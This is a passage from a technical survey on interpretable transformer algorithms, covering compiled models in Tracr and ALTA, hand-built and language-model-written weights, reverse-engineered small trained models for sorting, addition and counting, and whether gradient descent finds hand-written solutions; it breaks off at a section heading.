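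### What a compiled sort leaves to the MLPs

In the compiled sort, one of the MLPs does essential work. For distinct numbers, the program comes down to two lines:

```
target = selector_width(select(tokens, tokens, <))
output = aggregate(select(target, indices, ==), tokens)
```

(Lindner and colleagues print `<=` in the first line, which would also count the number itself and move every target one place too far. Their explanation counts only smaller numbers.)

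This is the two-layer sort from earlier, in which the weight on BOS reveals how many numbers are smaller.

| Part of the model | Result for 7, 5, 12, 3 |
|---|---|
| Attention, layer 1 | ⅓, ½, ¼, 1 |
| MLP, layer 1 | targets 2, 1, 3, 0, each as a one-hot vector |
| Attention, layer 2 | 3, 5, 7, 12 |
| MLP, layer 2 | no change |

The MLP in layer 1 takes the reciprocal, subtracts 1 and converts the result to a one-hot vector. The conversion is necessary because Tracr's attention heads accept only categorical queries and keys. Without this MLP, the target coordinates would stay at zero, no key would match any query, and every position in the second layer would attend to BOS.

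The attention-only sort described earlier avoids the MLP by adding a second head to the first layer and using two fractions directly as keys. Tracr could not generate that model, because the model's keys are numbers rather than one-hot vectors. The compiled sort and the attention-only sort count in the same way, but a researcher who expected to find the compiled sort's score table in layer 2 would not recognize the attention-only version.

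One-hot targets also take up coordinates. By Tracr's rules, sorting 100 numbers from a vocabulary of 100 takes a little over 400 coordinates, including 100 each for the tokens, positions, targets and output.

Repeated numbers are harder to handle. RASP breaks ties with the test "smaller, or equal and earlier," but Tracr does not allow a program to combine selects with "and" or "or." Adding two score tables shows why. A key scores 2 if it passes both tests, 1 if it passes one, and 0 if it passes neither. For "and," this works if BOS scores 1.5. For "or," the keys that score 1 and 2 should get equal attention, but after the multiplication by 100, the keys that score 2 get nearly all of it. Lindner and colleagues prove that no other score table solves this in general when the two tests use separate variables.

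A programmer can get around this by combining the variables first. An MLP can write a one-hot vector for every pair of token and position, but with 100 of each, that takes 10,000 coordinates. For sorting, Lindner and colleagues use fewer coordinates by adding a small multiple of the position to each number, so that no two are equal, and then sorting the results. This adds another elementwise step, and so another MLP, before the first comparison.

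### Rules and loops in ALTA

Tracr's MLPs are lookup tables. An MLP that takes two categorical inputs has a hidden unit for every pair of values, and each further input multiplies the number of combinations. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) describes a language and compiler that use transition rules instead. Each rule changes a variable when all of the rule's conditions hold. A variable keeps its value unless a rule changes it.

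Each rule takes one hidden unit, so 1,000 hidden units are enough to check whether a six-letter string is one of 1,000 known words. A full lookup table would need about 309 million, one for each possible string. Shaw and colleagues' largest program translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Its variables have more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations, but the compiled MLP has fewer than 2,000 hidden units.

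ALTA also has loops, which RASP lacks. All layers share the same weights, so the model applies the same rules repeatedly until a variable signals that it has finished. Like Tracr, ALTA leaves out layer normalization. Its attention heads are simpler than Tracr's because they only select keys that equal the query or belong to a set the query specifies.

The parity program shows how the parts work together. Each position holds a bit called `parity`, which starts as the input bit, and a marker called `done`, which starts as 1 at the first position only. Two heads fetch both values from the position to the left. If the left neighbor is done and the current position isn't, the MLP adds the neighbor's parity to its own and sets `done` to 1. One of the rules reads:

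```
if  done = 0,  done_left = 1,  parity_left = 1,  parity = 0
then  parity = 1
```

For the input 1, 0, 1, the answer moves one place to the right with each layer:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1, done | 0 | 1 |
| After layer 1 | 1, done | 1, done | 1 |
| After layer 2 | 1, done | 1, done | 0, done |

The ALTA program for parity uses N − 1 layers for an input of N bits. The attention-only construction uses two, but its score gap shrinks as the input grows, so longer inputs need larger weights or more precision. The ALTA program avoids this problem by storing only 0s and 1s and using more layers. In a version with relative positions, where heads look one place to the left without using the position number, the same weights work at every length.

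Shaw and colleagues also compile a one-layer parity program. A head counts the 1s, and the MLP has rules that map each possible count to even or odd. Longer inputs need more rules, so the program does not contradict the proof that no one-layer transformer of fixed size computes parity at every length.

Their addition program uses N + 2 layers to add numbers of up to N digits. The compiled model correctly added every pair they tested, using numbers of 1 to 50 digits.

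Shaw and colleagues find out how much of a program a set of examples uses by deleting every rule and condition that makes no difference on those examples. When they reduce the addition program using only three-digit numbers, it still works for numbers of any length. The one-layer parity program, reduced on strings of up to 20 bits, fails on strings with more than 20 ones because it has lost the rules for larger counts.

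In both of ALTA's parity programs, the MLP computes the exclusive-or or decides whether the count is even or odd, while attention only fetches or counts. ALTA therefore provides little evidence about what attention could do without MLPs.

### Where the arithmetic breaks down

A compiler's output is exact in theory, but computers store numbers with limited precision. The blog post *Implementing an SHA transformer by hand* describes this problem in a transformer meant to compute SHA-256, a hash function that processes a message in 512-bit blocks and outputs 256 bits. The author already had a RASP program for it, but in models compiled by Tracr, 0s and 1s became indistinguishable beyond about 400 tokens.

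The author does not identify the cause. Stray attention is unlikely, because a score gap of 50 keeps even hundreds of unwanted weights negligible. The reciprocal in `selector_width` is more plausible. When a head selects about 400 keys, adding or removing one changes its output by only 6 millionths, and the MLP must distinguish the two counts from that difference.

The author built the layers by hand, starting from Ben Newhouse's hand-written transformer for long addition. Every variable is a register, a coordinate that holds one bit at each position. Attention heads copy and shift the registers, and MLPs do the logic. For example, the "and" of bits a and b is ReLU(a + b − 1). A layer can only add to the residual stream, so to erase a register, an MLP has to compute the register's contents and subtract them.

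The shift uses yet another position encoding. Position i is a point on a circle, at an angle of i thousandths of a full turn. To fetch the token k places to the right, the head rotates its own position by k thousandths of a turn and compares it with the others:

```
s_ij  =  10^10 · cos(2π(j − i − k)/1000) / √d
```

Here d is the width of the residual stream. The factor has to be large because neighboring points on the circle are so close that the best cosine exceeds the next by only 0.00002. A gap of 10 between their scores would take a factor of about 500,000 times √d. With a factor of 10¹⁰ and d = 14, the gap is about 53,000 and the scores are near 2.7 billion. At that size, 32-bit floating-point numbers are 256 apart, so the shift works. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, they are about 17 million apart, and the target would tie with its neighbors.

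At the end of the sequence, a shift also has nothing to fetch, so the last position copies its own token and cafebeef becomes afebeeff. The author sets such positions to 0 with an extra "and." Adding two 32-bit numbers means computing the carries, shifting them and adding them back in. The model does this 32 times because it cannot check whether any carries are left. The whole program compiles to 26,000 lines of Python. The author says the transformer is right 100% of the time but shows only one hash, of "hello world." It matches in all 256 bits, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

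Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *LM²*, treat precision as a design constraint from the start. They compile a small trained story generator into 40 extra layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B, an open language model that runs in bfloat16. This format represents every whole number from −256 to 256 exactly, but not every larger one. They therefore train the generator with whole-number weights and on-off neurons, and limit the range of each sum. For a whole number z, two ReLUs then test exactly whether z has reached a threshold θ:

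```
ReLU(z − θ + 1) − ReLU(z − θ)   =   1 if z ≥ θ, and 0 otherwise
```

In Chawla and Dhiman's tests, the compiled generator produced the same characters as a separate integer version. The generator stores its memory in Gated DeltaNet layers, which keep a running state instead of using softmax attention.

Many of the attention-only constructions would not work in bfloat16. For example, the first-occurrence head for 1,000 tokens has a bonus of 5,000 and a penalty of 5 per position. Near 5,000, bfloat16 numbers are 32 apart, so if the model rounds its scores to bfloat16, several neighboring matches can get the same score.

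### Language models that write weights

In 2026, researchers began asking language models to write the weights themselves. A group at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote a network that plays a small version of the video game Breakout. GPT-6 Astra wrote all the weights in one reply and could not run any code.

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues repeated the experiment three times in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026). Astra's networks scored 514, 550 and 307 points, against 517 in the MIT experiment. The networks Astra wrote for mirrored and upside-down versions of the game averaged 515, so it was not copying a network from its training data. The MIT group had also trained a network of the same size, which scored 25, but Goworek and colleagues consider that baseline weak because other researchers have reported 679 with better-tuned training.

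Of the 20,486 weights in the MIT group's network, 815 are not zero. None of them belongs to an attention head. The game networks have two hidden layers of 32 units, and the total matches a plain feed-forward network with 600 inputs and 6 outputs exactly:

```
(600·32 + 32)  +  (32·32 + 32)  +  (32·6 + 6)  =  20,486
```

The network uses only 6 of the 32 units in its first layer to work out where the ball will land. The second layer moves the paddle there. Its input weights are in the hundreds, which makes smooth units act like switches, just as a large multiplier turns softmax into hard attention. Two language models, given the weights and the game's rules and source code, independently translated one of Astra's Breakout networks back into Python without running it. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that Goworek and colleagues tested. The same two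 models also translated the network when told nothing about the game.

Astra does much worse when it has no program to translate. Its networks for recognizing handwritten digits averaged 50% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82%, and training a network of the same size gives 97%.

In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) give a language model a small three-layer transformer and let it set the weights in code. The language model has 30 to 50 attempts and sees its score after each one, but may not train the network. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, all 26 runs on 13 algorithmic tasks, including sorting and multiplication, scored 100% on 2,000 new examples. On these tasks, the smallest network with a perfect score on the visible examples had a median size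 of 166 parameters.

The language model may also change the architecture, so these results don't show that attention does the computation. For the greatest common divisor, it wrote a block of three ReLU units that replaces a pair of numbers (A, B) with (|A − B|, min(A, B)) and repeats this 1,000 times. Starting from 12 and 18, the pairs are (6, 12), (6, 6), (0, 6) and (6, 0), which gives the answer 6. Mehta and colleagues test this network on numbers of up to three digits. The pair 999 and 1 takes exactly 1,000 steps, so the network would not have enough steps for 5,000 and 1.

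The best network for classifying sentences as positive or negative uses attention. Some heads shift the words so that neurons can recognize 1,515 hand-written word patterns, and a later attention layer detects earlier negations such as "not."

In *Don't Train It, Write It* (Rivadeneira Quintero, 2026), a Claude agent adds attention heads and neurons to existing language models, with gates that keep them switched off unless the prompt contains the right kind of problem. One addition for multiplying numbers of up to 20 digits has 100 heads and 6,252 neurons. The agent could try out multiplication only up to 6 digits, but in the final test its networks were correct at all the longer lengths that the original models could not handle. The agent had a manual describing a design that had worked before, so this result mostly measures how reliably it can carry out a known plan. The manual gave no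 design for two other tasks, on which 7 of the 10 sessions with Qwen2.5 produced a working network. Of all 50 sessions on tasks beyond simple addition, 5 ran out of time without producing anything.

For addition, all 10 sessions gave networks that made no mistakes on 3,000 test problems with up to 30 digits. However, the agent's own reports say that a carry may not get through 5 to 8 neighboring columns that each add up to 9, with the exact number depending on the session. The test provides almost no evidence about such cases, because random digits would produce on average only about 0.35 runs of five such columns in the entire test. The problem 444,444,445 + 555,555,555 could reveal the flaw, because the carry from the last column has to pass through eight such columns.

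## Small trained models taken apart to find their algorithm

Whereas a compiler turns an algorithm into weights, reverse engineering starts with a small transformer trained on a task with a known right answer and tries to work out its algorithm from the weights. Several of these trained models do the same tasks as the handwritten constructions, so one can compare the two attention head by attention head.

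Many of the models began as puzzles. In 2023 Callum McDougall ran a monthly series alongside ARENA, a training program for AI safety researchers. Each month's puzzle was a new trained model, released with the solution to the previous puzzle. Bau Lab, an interpretability group at Northeastern University, began a series in the same format, *Mech Interp Puzzles*, in 2026.

| Task | Layers | Heads per layer | MLP | Layer normalization |
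|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting different numbers (McDougall) | 1 | 2 | no | yes |
| Sorting, with and without repeats (Qi and Zhong) | 1 | 1 | no | no |
| Sign of a running sum | 1 | 1 | yes | not at the end |
| First character that occurs only once | 2 | 3 | no | yes |
| Adding two numbers | 2 | 3 | no | yes |
| Counting distinct symbols | 2 | 4 | no | no |

Most of the solutions rely on two tables for each head. The score table shows how strongly each token attends to every other token, and the output table shows how much attending to a token raises or lowers each possible answer. To check an explanation, researchers often ablate a head by replacing its output with a constant, such as its average, and see which inputs the model then gets wrong.

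### Sorting with two heads

McDougall's sorting model, from October 2023, takes a list of different numbers and writes it in sorted order after a separator, one token at a time. It follows the same rule as the hand-written sorting head, in which each number attends to the next larger one.

The hand-written version needs one head, but the trained model divides the vocabulary between two. One head handles roughly the numbers from 28 to 37, and the other handles most of the rest. In the output tables, each head strongly raises only the numbers in its own range.

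In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) retrained the model under many conditions and proposed an explanation for why two heads divide the work like this, based on the slope of the scores. In the hand-written head, the score falls by b for each step up in the vocabulary, so the scores for the numbers from 0 to 50 span 50b. With the same slope, the scores of a head that covers only ten consecutive numbers span 9b, so that head can have a much steeper slope without larger scores, which helps it tell close numbers apart.

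When Urdshals and Urdshals trained models on lists with closer numbers, the ranges were smaller and the slopes steeper. The product of the slope and the average gap between neighboring numbers stayed nearly constant, while the gap varied more than tenfold. This fits the explanation, but they did not change the slopes directly to see whether the model would then sort closer or wider lists better.

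The trained attention is also less accurate than the construction's. When three numbers are close together, the attention from the smallest often goes more to the largest than to the middle one. For example, if the model has just written 10 and the list also contains 12 and 13, the head may put most of its weight on 13, but the model still answers 12.

The output table makes up for the error. Attending to a number raises that number's logit a lot, but it also raises slightly smaller numbers a little and lowers slightly larger ones a little. With made-up values of 10, 4 and −4 for these effects, the logits are:

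| Attention | Logit for 12 | Logit for 13 |
|---|---|---|
| All on 12 | 10 | −4 |
| All on 13 | 4 | 10 |
| 40% on 12, 60% on 13 | 6.4 | 4.4 |

With these values, the model outputs 12 whenever 12 gets more than 30% of the attention. Someone who looked only at the attention pattern would predict the wrong answer here and might conclude that the model can't sort close numbers.

Large jumps do break the model. If 3 is followed by 40 in the sorted list, the model may fail to find the 40. Such jumps are rare in random lists. With ten different numbers from 0 to 50, the average gap is 4.7, and only about one neighboring pair in 200 is 20 or more apart. Training therefore did little to correct the model's scores for distant pairs.

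Urdshals and Urdshals measured this in their own version of the model. They divided the score tables into regions according to which head handled the numbers. Regions with close pairs each made up between 3% and 30% of the training data and had an average loss of 0.02 to 0.04. Among the regions with distant pairs, those that occurred in training each made up less than 0.5% of the data and had losses between 0.30 and 0.62. In one of these, the slope had the wrong sign, so larger numbers tended to get higher scores.

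A person who writes the score table applies the same rule to every pair of numbers, common or rare, but in the trained model the rule holds only where it was useful on the training lists.

### Sorting with and without repeated numbers

Qi and Zhong trained three even simpler sorting models, each with a residual stream of 56 coordinates and about 15,000 parameters. Two have a causal mask and write the sorted list after the input. The third has no mask and outputs the whole sorted list in one pass.

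| Model | Input | Average loss | Lists sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, no repeats | 10 numbers from 0 to 14 | 0.0006 | All 3,003 possible sets |
| Causal, with repeats | 10 numbers from 0 to 9 | 0.015 | 98.6% of random lists, 96.8% of harder ones |
| No mask, with repeats | 1 to 10 numbers from 0 to 9 | 0.0003 | All in the first tests |

The model without repeats comes closest to the hand-written sorting head. Its score table favors numbers larger than the current one, and among those, roughly, the smaller ones. The largest entries in its output table lie on the diagonal, so attending to a number makes the model output that number.

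Oddly, the score table shows that the head attends more from a number q to q itself than to numbers at least 6 larger. This does no harm for numbers at least 7 larger, because ten different numbers between 0 and 14 never leave a gap wider than 6. A gap of exactly 6 occurs in only 9 of the 3,003 sets. The model sorted those too, but Qi and Zhong suspect that it could do so only because all nine were in its training data. Its highest loss was on one of the nine, the list with 0 and 6 to 14.

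The model without a mask is the source of the formula f_r for the r-th smallest number, in which each number a adds min(0, a − x) to the logit of x. The weights match the formula in three respects:

- The output table has a peak for each number at the number itself, with straight lines on either side.
- The head attends about equally to all the numbers from 0 to 8, whatever their order.
- The weight on BOS, compared with the weight on a number, rises in nearly a straight line with the place r.

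The number 9 gets less attention than the formula prescribes. This doesn't affect the order of the logits when the vocabulary ends at 9, because min(0, 9 − x) is then 0 for every possible answer x. The model also departs from the formula at the first place, where it attends more to smaller numbers, as the hand-written minimum head does. A single head can therefore use one algorithm at the first place and another at the rest.

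Qi and Zhong then tested this model on a million more lists and found two that it sorted wrongly. For one 0 and seven 9s, it gave the second-smallest number as 5, which isn't in the list. The formula suggests that this case is hard because, at r = 2, f_r rises by only ½ for each step from 0 to 9. The right answer therefore leads by a narrow margin, and a small error in the weights can put the peak in the wrong place.

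The causal model with repeats makes similar mistakes. Given five 1s and five 9s, it writes an 8 in place of the first 9. Given six 8s and four 9s, it writes seven 8s. It was the least accurate of the three models. Yet its task looks easier than that of the model without a mask, because the list always has ten numbers and the causal model can see what it has already written.

The problem was that the model could see its own output. It attends almost equally among the numbers from 0 to 4, as the formula requires. Among the numbers from 5 to 9, it favors those larger than the current one, as the rule for lists without repeats requires. Qi and Zhong think the model mixes the two algorithms, though they aren't certain. The pattern that favors larger numbers appeared early in training, before the model partly shifted to equal attention.

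To test this idea, they gave the head the same query for every token, so its attention could no longer depend on the number the model had just written. The loss fell to about 0.0003 and accuracy rose to 100%. The original model could also have represented this solution by ignoring the current token. The rule based on the current token is probably easier to start learning, even though it fails when numbers repeat.

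### The sign of a running sum

McDougall's model from November 2023 reads whole numbers and outputs at each position whether their sum so far is negative, zero or positive. It has a single attention head followed by an MLP, so it isn't attention-only.

The head attends equally to all positions so far. Its value map sends each number s to s times a fixed vector u, so the head outputs the running mean times u. A positive multiple of u raises the logit for "positive", and a negative multiple raises the logit for "negative".

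So far, the model matches the 38-weight attention-only circuit Wilhelm designed. In the version worked out earlier, a multiplies the mean and c is the constant logit for "zero," so the circuit outputs "zero" only if the mean is within c/a of zero. That range is narrow enough to exclude every nonzero sum.

In the trained model, this band around zero is too wide. Without the MLP, the model is more than 50% accurate, but it usually answers "zero" when the mean is close to zero. The MLP corrects this using four neurons that detect a positive mean and two that detect a negative one. These neurons raise the correct logit and lower the opposite one.

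Wilhelm showed that the task doesn't require an MLP, both in the designed circuit and in the trained model. He removed the trained model's MLP and rewired what was left, and the accuracy stayed at 100%.

The two accounts of the loss seem to disagree. McDougall credited Wilhelm with showing that a model without an MLP can have a higher loss and still be 100% accurate, but Wilhelm says the 38-weight circuit has a smaller loss than the original model. Both can be right if McDougall meant the rewired model, for which Wilhelm's summary gives an accuracy but no loss. This is the most likely reading, though neither account gives figures that would settle it.

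An attention-only circuit can have a high or low loss at the same accuracy. On the input 0, +1, −3, +2, +1, +1, the circuit with a = 6 and c = 0.5 has an average loss of 0.40. Multiplying both a and c by 20 lowers the loss to 0.00003 without changing any answer. A designer can choose weights that large, but McDougall trained the original model with weight decay, which penalizes large weights. An MLP may therefore have been a way to lower the loss with a smaller penalty.

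### The first character that occurs only once

For August 2023, McDougall trained a model to output, at every position, the first character that has occurred exactly once so far.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | a | b | a | c | b |
| Answer | a | a | b | b | c |

The earlier two-layer construction, which compares each character's share of the input, also solves this task. The trained model also has two layers, but it adds up many pieces of evidence for and against each character instead of computing a list of shares. It is right about 99% of the time.

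Evidence against a character comes from duplicate-token heads in the first layer, which attend from a repeated character back to earlier copies of it. In one example, the second and third "a" both attend back to the first. The first layer's output then changes the second layer's keys, so that its heads attend more to repeated characters, and its values, so that attending to those characters lowers their logits.

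Other paths through the model raise the logits of likely answers. First-layer heads attend to early characters that differ from the current one. At position 2, this is enough to identify the first character as the right answer, because it is right exactly when the second character differs from it. At later positions, a difference only suggests that an early character is the answer, since that character may have recurred in between.

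These positive paths are hard to see in the attention patterns because many positions attend weakly to the same early character, and a second-layer head then attends weakly to all of those positions. McDougall found them with the path expansion of Elhage and colleagues, which here gives nine paths through a pair of heads. The expected paths have the largest total contributions to the right answer.

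The tables also show that one simple label doesn't always describe a head. The path that lowers a when it repeats also raises c when it occurs early. Of the second-layer heads, one handles a and c, another handles d, e, f and j, and the third handles b, g, h and i. McDougall says this architecture could have implemented many better algorithms than the one it learned, and guesses that even a more equal division of the letters would have helped.

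### Adding two numbers

The puzzle for September 2023 was a trained attention-only model that adds two numbers digit by digit. For each column, it must add two digits and a carry from the column to the right. The model finds the carry using only attention, while ALTA's compiled addition program uses an MLP for the column arithmetic.

A first-layer head ranks the digits in the order 0, 9, 1, 8, 2, 7, 3, 6, 4, 5 and attends to whichever of the two digits in a column comes first in that order. If that digit is 5 or more, the column produces a carry.

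| Digits | Digit the head attends to | Carry | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 2 | 2 | no | 9 |
| 7 and 3 | 7 | yes | 10 |
| 8 and 4 | 8 | yes | 12 |
| 5 and 4 | 4 | no | 9 |

The rule works for every pair of digits because the order ranks digits by their distance from 4.5, and the more distant digit determines whether the sum is above or below 9. If two digits are equally far from 4.5 on opposite sides, their sum is exactly 9. The lower digit comes first in the order, so the head correctly outputs no carry. In the weights, this is a maximum head with the digits in an unusual order, so a search for scores that rise or fall steadily with the digit would miss it.

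The model represents the sum of a column as a point on a circle, with 9 next to 0. By the end of the second layer, the answer depends on a single angle. The unembedding has ten evenly spaced directions, one for each digit, and the model outputs the digit whose direction is closest to that angle. The second-layer heads mostly attend to their own positions, and ablating them has less effect than ablating two of the first-layer heads.

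McDougall suspected that the model uses trigonometric identities to place the sums on the circle, but he didn't confirm it. He also didn't work out how the model passes a carry through several columns. Such carries were also the weak point of the addition networks that Claude wrote.

### Counting distinct symbols

Bau Lab's *Count Unique Tokens* (2026) examines a two-layer model that reads ten letters, each from a to j, and outputs how many different ones there are. The model has no position embeddings, so its only information about order comes from the causal mask. Of its 9,600 parameters, 704 are in the embedding, 704 in the unembedding, and 8,192 in the attention layers.

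A hand-written solution to this could use ten heads in a single layer. Each head detects one letter, as the b-finding head did, and writes 1 if the letter appears at least once and 0 otherwise. The outputs add up to the number of different letters, and the unembedding can turn this total into the right token, as it did for the running sum. The puzzle's model has only four heads per layer, so it can't give each letter its own head in one layer.

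A solution titled *Bau Lab May Mech Interp Puzzle* found that the model divides the letters into four groups, each with its own second-layer head.

| Letters | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| b | b attends only to itself or BOS, and no other letter attends to b | The head attends to b, or to BOS if there is no b |
| f | f puts 62% of its attention on itself | The head attends to f, or to g, d or h if there is no f |
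| a, d, g, h | Each head copies one of these letters to later positions | The head reads what has collected at the last position that isn't b or f |
| c, e, i, j | Each head copies one of these letters to the answer position | The head attends less to BOS for each letter found |

The model handles b and f in a way that resembles the hand-written letter detectors. For a, d, g and h, it carries a record along the sequence. Once an a has occurred, for example, every later letter except b and f attends to it through the same first-layer head, with a weight of 1.000. The last such position therefore holds a record of all four letters. Accuracy was 100% when the solver forced the second-layer head to read that position, but only 0.2% when the head had to read the first such position instead.

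The method for c, e, i and j is much less obvious. A first-layer head copies each of these letters to the answer position as a vector that points almost exactly opposite to the second-layer query and cancels part of it. The weaker query makes the second-layer head attend less to BOS, which raises the count because attention to BOS favors low counts. The score for BOS falls from 19.2 with none of the four letters to 11.6, 8.9, 6.3 and 3.6 as more of them appear.

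The drop is 7.6 for the first letter and about 2.7 for each of the others, yet each letter has to raise the count by one. The solution includes no detailed explanation of how the later steps turn these unequal drops into equal increases.

Ablation gives strong evidence for the four groups because it shows that each second-layer head matters only for its own group's letters. When the solver ablated one of these heads, the model got every count wrong if the input contained letters from that head's group and every count right if it didn't. The wrong counts were too low by about the number of different letters from that group.

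The heads in this model divide the vocabulary, as they did in the sorting model and the first-unique-character model. A person would normally write one rule for all ten letters, because they are interchangeable in the task. If they are also interchangeable in the training data, only the random starting weights and example order can explain why b has its own head and c doesn't. A second training run could then produce the same four methods for different letters, or different methods.

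### Finding the maximum

Bau Lab's *Max of List* (2026) describes two attention-only models, both 100% accurate. The easier one has a single layer and reads numbers from 0 to 9. The harder one has two layers and reads numbers from 0 to 99 as two separate digits, so it must first combine the tens and the ones.

An unsigned and unfinished analysis, *How to read Head 3's OV matrix after finding max-selective attention*, looks at the four heads of the easier model. In a sample of 10,000 lists, one head always gave its highest score among the numbers to a copy of the maximum, and it put 99% of its weight on such copies. Another head attended only to special tokens that aren't numbers. The first head's behavior fits the hand-written maximum head, but the analysis had not yet checked the output table, so the head may find the maximum while other parts of the model turn it into the answer.

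*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) gives a much fuller account of a similar model. The model has one attention head, no MLP and no layer normalization, and it finds the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. A number's attention score rises with its size and hardly depends on the query or on the positions. The output table mostly copies the attended number. Removing the influence of position on the scores left the average accuracy at 99.9%.

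The score rises by an average of 1.236 for each step up in the vocabulary, so a number gets about 3.4 times the weight of the next smaller one. This is barely enough for the hardest lists, where the other three numbers are all one below the maximum and have a combined weight of 3 for every 3.4 on the maximum. With perfect copying, the score would have to rise by more than ln 3, or about 1.10, per step to get these lists right. A person setting the slope by hand could choose 10, which would also be safe for longer lists.

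Copying fails for small numbers. In the output table, the diagonal entry is the largest in its row only for numbers above about 6 or 7. This affects only about one in 10,000 random lists of four, because all four numbers have to be that small.

Gross and colleagues also tested how much of the model's accuracy the explanation accounts for. Running the model on all 16.8 million possible lists gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. A proof that checks the scores, the copying and the direct path separately takes about 2²⁵ operations, about four million times fewer, and guarantees an accuracy of 95%. More compact proofs rely more heavily on the explanation, and the best of them guarantees only about 70%.

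The guarantee weakens because a proof must cover the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. Each score and each copy has small irregularities that do little harm in the actual model, but nobody has a simple rule for how they combine. "Attend to larger numbers and copy them" therefore summarizes the model correctly but doesn't fully describe its weights.

### How common a mechanism is

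Taking apart one model can show that training can produce a mechanism, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens. A mechanism that appears in only 5% of training runs could still turn up in the first model someone examines. Of the studies above, only the one by Gross and colleagues has enough models to estimate the frequency. They trained 151 models from different random starting weights and found similar behavior in all of them. If none of them is an exception, then with 95% confidence, fewer than about 2% of such runs would be. This bound applies only to runs with the same task, architecture and training method.

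Changing the training data can change the mechanism even if the task stays the same. Urdshals and Urdshals varied how evenly the numbers in the lists were spaced while keeping the average gap similar. With the most varied gaps, the two heads divided the vocabulary between them, as in McDougall's model. With less varied gaps, one head copied every number, and the other attended to the same numbers but slightly lowered their logits. With the least varied gaps, training almost switched one head off.

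Ablating the head that lowers logits left the accuracy unchanged and made the loss slightly worse, even though the head appears to work against the sort. Urdshals and Urdshals found that it makes the model more confident in the right answer. A similar head in GPT-2, an early language model, seems to reduce overconfidence instead.

Urdshals and Urdshals trained the standard version of the model from three sets of random starting weights. The results hardly differed, apart from one more or one fewer range of numbers, but three runs are too few to rule out a rare alternative.

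Language models can reliably develop the same kind of head, but in different layers. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) compares previous-token heads, which attend to the previous token, in several versions of a small language model, Pythia-14M, trained from different random seeds. Attention to the previous token developed very similarly during training, but the layers where it ended up varied considerably. A claim such as "the third layer contains a previous-token head" may therefore hold for only some versions, even if every version has such a head somewhere.

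McDougall's model learned to compute a running mean with equal attention, just as a person would write it. Equal attention also solves a closely related task, deciding whether most of the bits in a string are 1s, but none of the models trained in *what transformers learn when they solve majority* learned that solution. With enough data, about nine in ten runs succeeded, and all of those learned a different solution that groups the inputs into clusters.

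## Whether training finds the algorithm a person would write

A construction proves that suitable weights exist, but training may not reach them. Gradient descent, the usual training method, starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them slightly to lower the loss. It may find a different algorithm from the one a person would write, or get stuck before it finds any. The models in the following experiments all have MLPs, so none is attention-only.

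### Training on answers and on attention patterns

Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of exactly the sizes their RASP programs require. For each of eight tasks, they trained four models on 50,000 sequences of up to 100 tokens, using a loss that depended only on the answers. The best model for each task was at least 99.5% accurate, except on listing tokens by frequency, where it reached 96.0%.

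High accuracy did not mean that a model ran the program. The models' attention patterns matched the program's for only one task, the histogram with BOS. They partly matched for reversal and differed for the other six tasks.

In the reversal model, the second-layer head attends to the mirror position, as in the program. In the first layer, the program attends equally to every position to find the length, but the trained head attends most to the last position. This could also work, because the number of the last position gives the length.

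Weiss and colleagues tested whether a trained transformer can follow the program at all. For three tasks, they added a second loss term that penalized the squared difference between the model's attention patterns and the program's.

| Task | Answers only, best of four models | Answers and attention, one model |
|---|---|---|
| Double histogram | 99.58% | 99.9% |
| Sorting | 99.96% | 99.0% |
| Listing tokens by frequency | 95.99% | 99.9% |

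All three models trained with the extra loss term learned patterns similar to the program's. In the double histogram of aaabbccdef, for example, each d, e and f should get the answer 3, because three different letters occur once. The program counts the copies of each letter in the first layer, then attends in the second layer to the first copy of every letter with the same count. Gradient descent can reach this solution if the loss rewards it, but training on answers alone produced other patterns. The accuracies aren't strictly comparable, because the models with the extra term trained for 250 passes through the data instead of 100.

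### Training with fewer layers or heads

Weiss and colleagues also trained models smaller than the programs require. The table gives average accuracies in percent.

| Task | Program's size | Full size | One head fewer per layer | One layer fewer | One layer fewer, twice the heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 2 layers, 1 head | 99.9 | – | 23.1 | 41.2 |
| Double histogram | 2 layers, 2 heads | 99.0 | 73.5 | 40.5 | 83.5 |
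| Sorting | 2 layers, 1 head | 99.8 | – | 99.0 | 99.9 |
| Listing tokens by frequency | 3 layers, 2 heads | 93.9 | 92.1 | 84.0 | 90.2 |

Sorting accuracy barely drops when the model has one layer fewer. The one-layer models attend almost equally to the whole input, so they probably use the bucket sort, which works because there are only 100 possible tokens. The RASP program therefore has more layers than sorting needs. For the other tasks, the drop in accuracy suggests that the program's size is close to the minimum, but training may instead have missed a smaller solution.

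In *Systematic Generalization and Emergent Structures in Transformers Trained on Structured Tasks* (Li and McClelland, 2022), the second layer did matter for a sorting task. Each item has one of five shapes, one of five colors and one of five textures. The model outputs the items one at a time, sorted by shape, then color, then texture. After training on lists of 5 to 25 items, two-layer models with one head per layer sorted lists of those lengths almost perfectly and made few errors on lists of up to 50. One-layer models could place items that nearly always come first or last, but failed on items in the middle.

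In the two-layer models, the first head spreads its attention over unsorted items with the same shape as the current one. The second attends almost exclusively to the next item in the sorted list.

The hand-written sorting head needs only one layer, but it relies on one-hot tokens. Here each item's vector is the sum of a shape part, a color part and a texture part, so for a given current item, the score of any other item is also a sum of three terms.

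Suppose the current item is a purple square, squares come before pentagons, the colors go from red to purple to blue, and all textures are the same. If a blue square and a blue pentagon are left, the square must score higher, so the shape term must favor squares. But if only a red pentagon is left, it must score higher than a red square that the model has already written, so the shape term must favor pentagons, and no single head can do both.

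### A running sum that uses the model's own answers

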